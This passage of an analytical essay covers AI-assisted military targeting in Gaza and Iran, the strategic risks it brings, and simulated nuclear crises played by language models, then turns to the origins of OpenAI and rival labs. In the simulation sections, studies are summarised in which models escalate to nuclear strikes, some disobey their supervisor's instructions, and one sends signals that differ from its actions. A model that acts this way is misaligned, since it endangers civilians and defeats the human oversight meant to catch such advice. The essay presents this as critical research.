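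A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's home. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. He then needed an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

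The officers said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after analysts had checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. At 90 per cent accuracy, 33,300 of them would have been militants and 3,700 would have been marked in error. The error rate was probably higher when the list was that long, because Israel put the entire membership of Hamas at about 30,000. Even allowing for the smaller Islamic Jihad, Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza. The officers also said that a looser definition of "operative" brought in police and civil defence workers, some of whose data had been used to train the system.

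The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to *The Guardian*, it said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. IDF directives require an analyst to verify every target independently and a commander to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

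The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of an Israeli military data science centre gave in Tel Aviv in 2023. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He added that people make the final decision. It is harder to know whether officers made the checks that the directives require in the first weeks of the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of Israel's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, analysts could approve bad targets even when they follow every rule.

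### Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that they had used Claude, which the military accessed through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson declined to say whether any operation had used the model (Fox News, *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*).

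The report also did not establish what Claude did in the raid. According to a press account reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*, Claude's role was unclear, and the Venezuelan defence ministry put the death toll at 83. The model might have summarised documents or helped to plan the assault. The raid is therefore poor evidence for any claim about AI and the decision to use force.

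US officials have said far more publicly about the use of AI in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces were using several AI tools to sift data. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven combined intelligence, matched units to targets and proposed courses of action. In court filings that became public in June, the government disclosed that a version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, had also run inside Maven during the war. Stanley said the result was more than 2,000 munitions used against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

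Claude's part in Iran is less certain. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reports in *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority. It also reportedly recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would say how Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, whose company makes Maven, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large operation driven by AI, in an interview covered by Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

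### Does it make war cheaper?

Governments considering an attack have to weigh the likely deaths among their own troops, the money, the time and the opposition at home. One argument is that if software lets a small staff run a fast campaign, these burdens look smaller to leaders, who then choose war more often.

The smaller staff needed for AI-assisted targeting is a weak explanation of why governments start wars. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though its targeting cell needed 2,000 people, and a shortage of analysts is unlikely to have made any president call off a war. Targeting software does not refill missile stocks or stop the other side from retaliating. None of the evidence from Venezuela or Iran shows that AI was the deciding factor in the decision to attack. The reduction in staff may matter more for smaller states, because many armies could assemble a cell of 20 but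 never one of 2,000.

The argument is stronger when applied to how long a war can continue. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that after about ten days of bombing in 2021, and three weeks in 2014, the air force had no targets of military value left. This shortage put some pressure on the government to stop. Gospel eased the shortage, and a senior officer told *The Jerusalem Post* in 2023 that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

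The pace of bombing can be compared across several campaigns. +972 Magazine gathered the figures for Gaza, the latest of which came from the military's spokesperson. Klare reports the White House's count for Iran.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
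| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, from February 2026 | more than 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

In 2021 Israel already had its AI target centre but struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. The rate tripled only after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the army changed its rules about what it could hit. According to the officers, it now treated every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target at home. It also bombed many high-rises and public buildings that it classed as "power targets", which made up half of all targets in the first five days. The political decision came first, and the software then supplied enough targets to carry it out for months. Without Gospel and Lavender, the army would probably have had too few analysts to sustain the same policy.

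The Iranian figures are harder to interpret. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. But planners can prepare a first day's targets years in advance, especially fixed air defences and factories. The US-led coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq in six weeks in 1991 without such software, although many of those aircraft carried no bombs. Al-Monitor puts the pace in Iran after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day. This is better evidence of what Maven adds, because by then planners must have been finding new targets as forces destroyed the old ones.

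### Less time to check

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with Cooper's statement that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. How much protection this gives depends on what the human can find out before deciding. Checking all 37,000 people on Lavender's list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name, and 18,500 hours at half an hour a name. An army under pressure to produce targets has a reason to prefer the shorter check, and the Israeli officers described that pressure.

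People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations, particularly when it has usually been right. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it explains how review can become a formality without anybody ordering it. One of the officers said he and his colleagues cut back their checks after they saw that Lavender was mostly correct.

Blame for the worst known error of the Iran war is difficult to assign. On 28 February a US cruise missile struck a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school stood on a former military site, and American intelligence maps had not recorded its conversion to civilian use. Citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, Klare reports that the site was on an AI-generated target list compiled without adequate human supervision. He also calls AI's role unclear, and officials told *The New York Times* that human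 error was a more likely cause than new technology. The two explanations are compatible. An outdated map is a human failing, but software that turns maps into targets within seconds gives people less chance to notice it.

Mistakes of this kind could also start a confrontation with a major power. In September 2026 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that a US special operations intelligence report written partly with AI had wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already airborne when further checks exposed the error. Because the error was caught in time, the episode can support either side of the argument, but it suggests that the danger extends beyond target lists to the reports commanders use to make decisions.

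### The case for better information

Supporters of these systems reply that war without them is worse. They say an exhausted analyst who consults eight or nine separate systems will miss things, including civilians. Maven can show friendly forces, enemy forces and the civilian population on one map. They add that anger does not affect software. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender's errors said he still trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

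OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that Gospel finds the enemy faster and has reduced civilian casualties. The military has published no data to test this claim.

By a rough comparison, Palestinian deaths per target struck nearly doubled between the 2014 war and November 2023, after Israel introduced a system that was supposed to reduce them. The UN counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in the 2014 war, or about 0.4 for each target. By 11 November 2023 its figures, which relied on Gaza's health ministry, showed 11,078 Palestinians killed, or about 0.74 for each of the 15,000 targets that Israel had struck by the day before. These totals include fighters, ground combat caused some of the deaths in both wars, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules on its use. But the increase suggests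 that any improvement in accuracy was smaller than the effect of everything else that changed.

Israeli forces located the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in October 2023 with the help of an AI tool that analysed phone calls, according to *The New York Times*. The strikes that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians. The information was good enough to find him, and the army accepted the civilian deaths.

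Better information can therefore reduce errors about who or where a target is, but commanders still decide how many bystanders they are prepared to kill and what to do with the time the software saves. They could keep the number of strikes constant and review each one for longer. According to RUSI's commentary, AI could make targeting more precise, but Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy. The tenfold increase that CSIS attributes to Maven is also an increase in the number of strikes. Supporters have a sound argument about what the technology could do, but so far little evidence that any army at war has used it that way.

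### What China and Russia have done

A rival that watched the first day of the Iran war could conclude that its own radars, headquarters and missile sites might be destroyed within hours. In a crisis, it would then have more reason to strike first or to let local commanders fire without waiting for orders. American suppliers have encouraged this conclusion. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, divided the world into haves and have-nots and said that a system that cuts the time between detection and attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Under the deterrence model, such a display keeps enemies cautious, whereas under the spiral model it encourages them to build the same thing.

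China was investing in military AI years before the wars in Gaza and Iran. In its 2019 defence white paper, it said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers treat this as the stage after mechanised and computer-networked war, with AI in every branch of the armed forces. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from 2020 procurement records that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and AI for target recognition, logistics and equipment maintenance.

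Some of this is ordinary modernisation, such as contracts for predicting when an engine will fail. The work on command and targeting looks more like a response to the United States. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, under which Chinese forces would use AI and large data sets to find weak points in an opponent's military system and strike them from land, sea, air or space. The concept closely resembles the American plan to connect all sensors and weapons, of which Maven is now a central part. The Pentagon has an interest in finding such parallels, but Chinese officers do write openly about countering American networks.

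Chinese researchers at the Academy of Military Science and other institutes have also built directly on an American product. Their 2024 paper describes ChatBIT, a military intelligence assistant built from Meta's open-weight model Llama. There is no public evidence that the Chinese military has deployed it. Still, the project shows that a rival may need to spend little to copy part of a capability once someone has released a capable model.

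There is less evidence about Russia. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022. Russian military journals discuss AI for command posts and robotic weapons. But Russia's recent purchases have been driven mainly by the war in Ukraine, where both armies need drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, so it would be hard to trace those purchases to Maven.

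The rivalry between the United States and China and Russia is older than the AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Venezuela and Iran, and each side cites the other. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary who founded Project Maven the following year, said the United States needed a tactical advantage that China and Russia could not easily replicate. Chinese planners then studied the American effort as both a model and a threat. The evidence here does not show that Gaza, Venezuela or Iran caused a particular Chinese or Russian purchase. The best procurement figures for China predate all three, and evidence of a response to the Iran war would take time to appear in contracts.

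These systems also spread through sales to allies. NATO members already use Maven, which had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS calculates that the total is now around 80,000 if Palantir is right that its user base doubles every six months. Suppliers' objections have not slowed this growth much. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line, and for 2027 it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for directing fire.

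## Crisis simulations with language models and the nuclear risk

The targeting software in Gaza and Iran dealt with conventional weapons. Nuclear-armed states could use similar software to search for each other's missiles and ask a language model for advice in a crisis. Since 2024 researchers have tested such advice by having models play national leaders in simulated crises. The models often escalated, and in the best-known experiment they turned to nuclear weapons in nearly every game. How far these results apply to a real crisis depends on the rules of the games and on how much officials would rely on a model.

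### Second strikes and warning time

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for an advantage. It rests mainly on retaliation, because an attacker gains nothing by striking first if the other state can absorb the attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace how the United States and the Soviet Union reached this position. The Americans held a large lead in the 1940s and 1950s. As it shrank, states sought a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and hit back, and from the 1960s neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war. Later treaties limited weapons that upset the balance, including missile defences, since a state that could shield its cities might risk an attack. New START, which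 capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

States protect their second-strike nuclear missiles largely by hiding them in submarines and on trucks that travel back roads. AI could weaken this protection by searching sonar, radar and satellite data faster than human analysts can. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The rival has only a 12 per cent chance of finding them all, and misses two on average. If better software raises the chance of finding each launcher to 99 per cent, the chance of finding all 20 rises to 82 per cent.

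The attacker would still have to destroy every launcher before any of them moved or fired, which is much harder than finding them. But the country that owns them cannot know how well its rival can now find them, so it may build more launchers or prepare to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack.

Firing on warning leaves very little time to decide, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. AI could help by establishing sooner whether an alarm is real. It could also make matters worse if each side expects the other to decide faster and shortens its own deliberations to keep up. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects military planners to rely more on AI when time is extremely short. The Pentagon is already bringing AI and nuclear command closer together. Fujimoto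 and Benz report that nuclear command and control is one of five priorities in its strategy for linking sensors and commanders, which uses AI to interpret the data.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations. The simulations ran over several turns, and another model described the consequences of the decisions. The possible actions ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and the researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

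All five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the game, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some drifted into arms races. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. The most quoted justification for a nuclear strike came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant. "We have it! Let's use it," it wrote of its nuclear arsenal, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. No army would take advice from such a model, so the quote is weak evidence about products on sale.

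*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added the human comparison that study lacked, by giving the same crisis between the United States and China to national-security experts and to language models. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for a decision. One model imitating a committee is a poor substitute for a real committee, because the simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the differences found among people.

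The models of 2024 are now obsolete, but newer ones still escalate. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1. Some disobeyed their supervisor's instructions and ordered nuclear strikes, and models that reasoned for longer were no safer.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and better technology, the other with a much larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

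On every turn, a model first assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chooses an action, which need not match. Both sides choose simultaneously. The 30 possible actions form an escalation ladder, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each action has a value: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for a return to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, including attacks on population centres. The models receive descriptions of the actions but not these numbers. The side that chooses the action with the higher value generally gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points wins the game.

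| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Action matched signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. Nine of the 21 games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two conditions. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened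 Claude's cities and won.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side moved to a lower rung after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at 450 or above on the ladder. This is how rivals behave in Jervis's spiral model. The deterrence model fits GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines, where its opponents learned that it would hold back and took territory from it.

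### What the headline figures count

Most news reports led with the finding that a side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. Payne counts every game in which a side reached rung 450 or higher, but two of the rungs above 450 are threats: a demand for surrender with missiles aimed at cities (850) and a final warning (950). He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon, so the 95 per cent may include a few games in which nobody used one.

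Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a model picks a nuclear-level action, the game has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three rungs on the escalation ladder, and only the side whose action was raised learns that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the rule raised both to 1,000, the level of strategic nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique, makes the same point.

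Jacobs misreads the same rule when she reports that unintended escalation in 86 per cent of the games shows models escalating further than their own reasoning supported. The game imposed these accidents at random. Each nuclear-level action had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, so 20 such actions give an 88 per cent chance of at least one, however careful the players are.

The evidence of deception also calls for caution, because part of it may come from the uneven spacing of the escalation ladder. Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points. He reports that Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time on the lower rungs, up to 200, but that between 200 and 500 it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases. He interprets this as building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it later. But a model can signal border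 raids (50), start an all-out conventional war (100) and still be counted as matching its signal, whereas between 175 and 950 a difference of a single rung counts as a mismatch. The spacing does not explain why Claude's mismatches at the higher levels were almost always upwards.

It is also unclear whom a false signal could deceive. In Payne's description of a turn, the opponent sees the signal only on the next turn, together with the action, but elsewhere he treats signals as a way of communicating before the action is known. If opponents see both together, a false signal can affect a reputation but cannot mislead anyone about the move it announces. In one of his main examples, Payne says GPT-5.2 used its reputation for restraint to hide a final strike, but on that turn it signalled 725 and chose 725, and the accident rule escalated the move to the final strike.

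### Tests with other rules

No one appears to have repeated Payne's game exactly, but several teams have tested models of the same generation under different rules. The largest test comes from CSIS, the Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

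In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's much higher ones, because he counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. With a 2 per cent chance at each decision, 40 independent decisions would produce at least one nuclear strike 55 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison uses Payne's individual actions, of which at least 268 of roughly 650, or about 41 per cent, were nuclear signals, threats or strikes, against 8 to 23 per cent in the benchmark. His models were still more aggressive, but the difference is smaller than the headlines suggest.

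Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, a variation that an official who asks only once would not notice.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject, since it offers a version of Meta's Llama for planning military operations. Scale AI and CSIS have published the prompts and answers, so others can check the results.

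A smaller experiment removed every strategic reason for restraint. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor morality. GPT-5.2, which had been cautious in Payne's open-ended games, launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing.

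Touchent's title refers to the effect of language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, the rate was 93 per cent when the model was told to reason in English and 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so translation is not a general remedy. But two allied governments could ask the same model the same question and get different advice because their staffs work in different languages.

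Some results are less alarming. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in simulations of four real crises. The models chose much as people did in the opening rounds and diverged later, and they justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. Such language is only limited reassurance, since GPT-5.2 described its last nuclear strikes in Payne's game as "controlled". The causes of escalation also remain uncertain, as League and Dawson (2026) acknowledge in the title of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*, which reports a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute.

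### Did the rules invite escalation?

Payne's scenarios put strong pressure on the players. In one, both sides are told that whoever strikes first will probably survive and whoever hesitates faces annihilation. In another, they are told that defeat means prison or execution for the leadership, and that all options must be considered despite the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons. In a third, whoever holds more territory on turn 15 wins everything. A player that is behind on the last turn has nothing more to lose by escalating, because civilian deaths do not affect the score.

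The scoring also discourages concessions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the less forceful side loses territory, and the models could see this happen from turn to turn.

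Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the problem to the training texts. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model that learns from the public record will therefore overestimate how readily leaders would use these weapons.

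The rules and wording of the simulations do not fully explain the results. Payne's three models all played under the same rules, yet when GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Touchent's prompt always made launching the winning move, but some models still declined. Real crises also involve deadlines and threats to a regime's survival, and a frightened official might describe them to a model in much the same words. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by at most 8 percentage points, and for most models the change was not statistically significant. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to account for Payne's results, and the combination of a score, a deadline and an opponent that retaliates probably matters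 more.

Critics add that the players have nothing real at stake. Zhao suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do, and Panda and Reddie conclude that researchers can learn something about models from games between them, but little about how human leaders would behave. They are right about predicting leaders, but the objection is weaker when the purpose is to test an adviser, because a model advising a president in a real crisis would also have nothing to lose.

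### Advice in a crisis

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but he told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

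A language model can influence a leader's decision by shaping the options the leader sees. Military staffs usually prepare a few courses of action for a leader to compare. If a model drafts them and never includes a concession, the leader will choose from a list that omits one way of ending the crisis. A model used to analyse intelligence could also exaggerate an adversary's readiness to fire. That could lead its user to raise the alert level, which would give the adversary a reason to do the same.

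In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) consider it inevitable that governments will soon use AI more directly in decisions to go to war. They worry more about leaders handing over their judgement than about machines escaping control. Because a language model's text reads as if the arguments had been weighed, people may trust it more than a table of probabilities. This would strengthen the automation bias seen in Israeli officers' use of Lavender.

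The best evidence on the other side comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group judged AI more realistically and was less prone to automation bias, so training may reduce the danger. But an experiment cannot reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a nuclear alert. Training also does not help if standing procedures require officers to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, a possibility the study acknowledges, because even an unbiased officer will then pass on bad advice.

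Some safeguards would be simple. Staff could ask more than one model each question, repeat it several times, and require at least one option that involves a concession. But these steps take time, and a government with 20 minutes to decide may skip them.

### When rivals use the same models

A few companies could advise several governments at once. Erskine and Miller report that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to supply American defence agencies through contractors. Their models are also available in much of the rest of the world. The United States and China are unlikely to share a supplier for their most sensitive work, but regional rivals without leading laboratories of their own, such as India and Pakistan, have fewer choices.

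One danger is that rivals using the same model make the same mistake. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of misreading an explosion near a border as an enemy attack. If two rivals use unrelated models, both will misread it only 0.25 per cent of the time, and when only one does, the other can try to reassure it. If they use the same model and it tends to fail on the same evidence, the chance that both are wrong could approach 5 per cent. A faulty update from the supplier would reach both governments together, but so would a correction, which gives the company an unusual opportunity to make both sides safer at once.

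If both sides use the same model, each can also rehearse a crisis against it. A government that can run its rival's AI adviser through a simulated crisis a thousand times may learn when the adviser recommends backing down, and push up to that point. Claude's defeat by GPT-5.2 in the last turns of their game shows the risk of this, since restraint in one situation did not carry over to another. The instability that Jensen and colleagues measured would make such forecasts even less reliable.

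The same model gives different countries different advice. Averaged over the eight models in the benchmark, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. India was also near the bottom. Some of the difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion. But if Panda and Reddie are right that public threats overstate what leaders would do, a model that reflects those threats would overstate Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons, both to Pakistan's own generals and to Indian officers who ask it what Pakistan will do next.

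Payne's games in which a model played against itself suggest that the choice of model matters more than whether both sides use the same one. The game between two copies of Claude reached the nuclear rungs of the escalation ladder on turn 4 and was over by turn 7, while the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 was still going on turn 40. These were single games in different scenarios, so they show only that both outcomes are possible.

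A new privately funded laboratory would give governments another model to consult, but advice from a different supplier is not necessarily independent. In the benchmark's crisis scenarios, DeepSeek and GLM gave the most similar answers, though they came from separate Chinese companies, while ERNIE, also Chinese, was the least inclined to recommend nuclear options. When asked whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, all eight models answered no at least 99 per cent of the time.

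## OpenAI and the laboratories founded as counterweights

The three models in Payne's nuclear game came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's founders started the laboratory in 2015 mainly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Some of OpenAI's senior staff later left to found Anthropic, one of its first funders founded xAI, and its chief scientist founded Safe Superintelligence. All four laboratories raised private money on the promise of building powerful AI more safely than the people already working on it.

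### What OpenAI's founders feared

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit owning the technology on the world's behalf. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange from court records and OpenAI's own releases.

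Musk was most afraid of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said he was worried about an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

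Musk and Altman designed OpenAI as a check on a company rather than a government. Governments appear in the early emails mainly as regulators, whose rules Altman promised to support. Musk did worry about governments elsewhere, writing on Twitter in September 2017 that competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

OpenAI's founders may have overestimated DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. American planners reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles. This rule is sensible for any competitor that might lose a race, but if all of them follow it, they all hurry more than the facts justify.

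### The billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk objected that this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed $1 billion, promising to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI announced the $1 billion in December 2015 on behalf of Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other backers, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

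According to OpenAI's account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was about one-seventh of the pledge. Altman's requests at the time were modest. In February 2016 he asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to a court exhibit in the Tech Emails archive.

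The $1 billion therefore worked more as a signal to recruits than as a budget. OpenAI was bidding against DeepMind for researchers before it had done any research. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counter-offers. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

Donations could not pay for the computers. Musk later wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI had been founded to balance one technology giant, but it came to depend on another, Microsoft. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion that year to more than $13 billion by 2024. Investors in a $6.6 billion round in late 2024 could turn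 their money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. It made that change in October 2025, which left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe. He has also said that pursuing one's own vision with trusted people is more productive than continuing to argue with somebody else's.

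Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and registered xAI in March 2023. Two weeks later, an open letter that he had signed called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a television interview that April, he promised a "third option" alongside Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft, and said that an AI devoted to seeking the truth would be unlikely to destroy humanity.

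Sutskever left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion in cash within three months, as much as OpenAI's backers had pledged in 2015.

Each founding added a competitor, and the last three were reactions to a laboratory that was itself supposed to be the safe alternative. Anyone who distrusts the newest laboratory can use the same reasoning to justify another, so the sequence could continue indefinitely. It could do so without anyone having bad intentions, which makes it look more like Jervis's spiral than like resistance to an aggressor.

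The effect on speed is harder to establish. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames their split for a race-like dynamic. Both are journalists' judgements, which cannot be tested against a decade without OpenAI.

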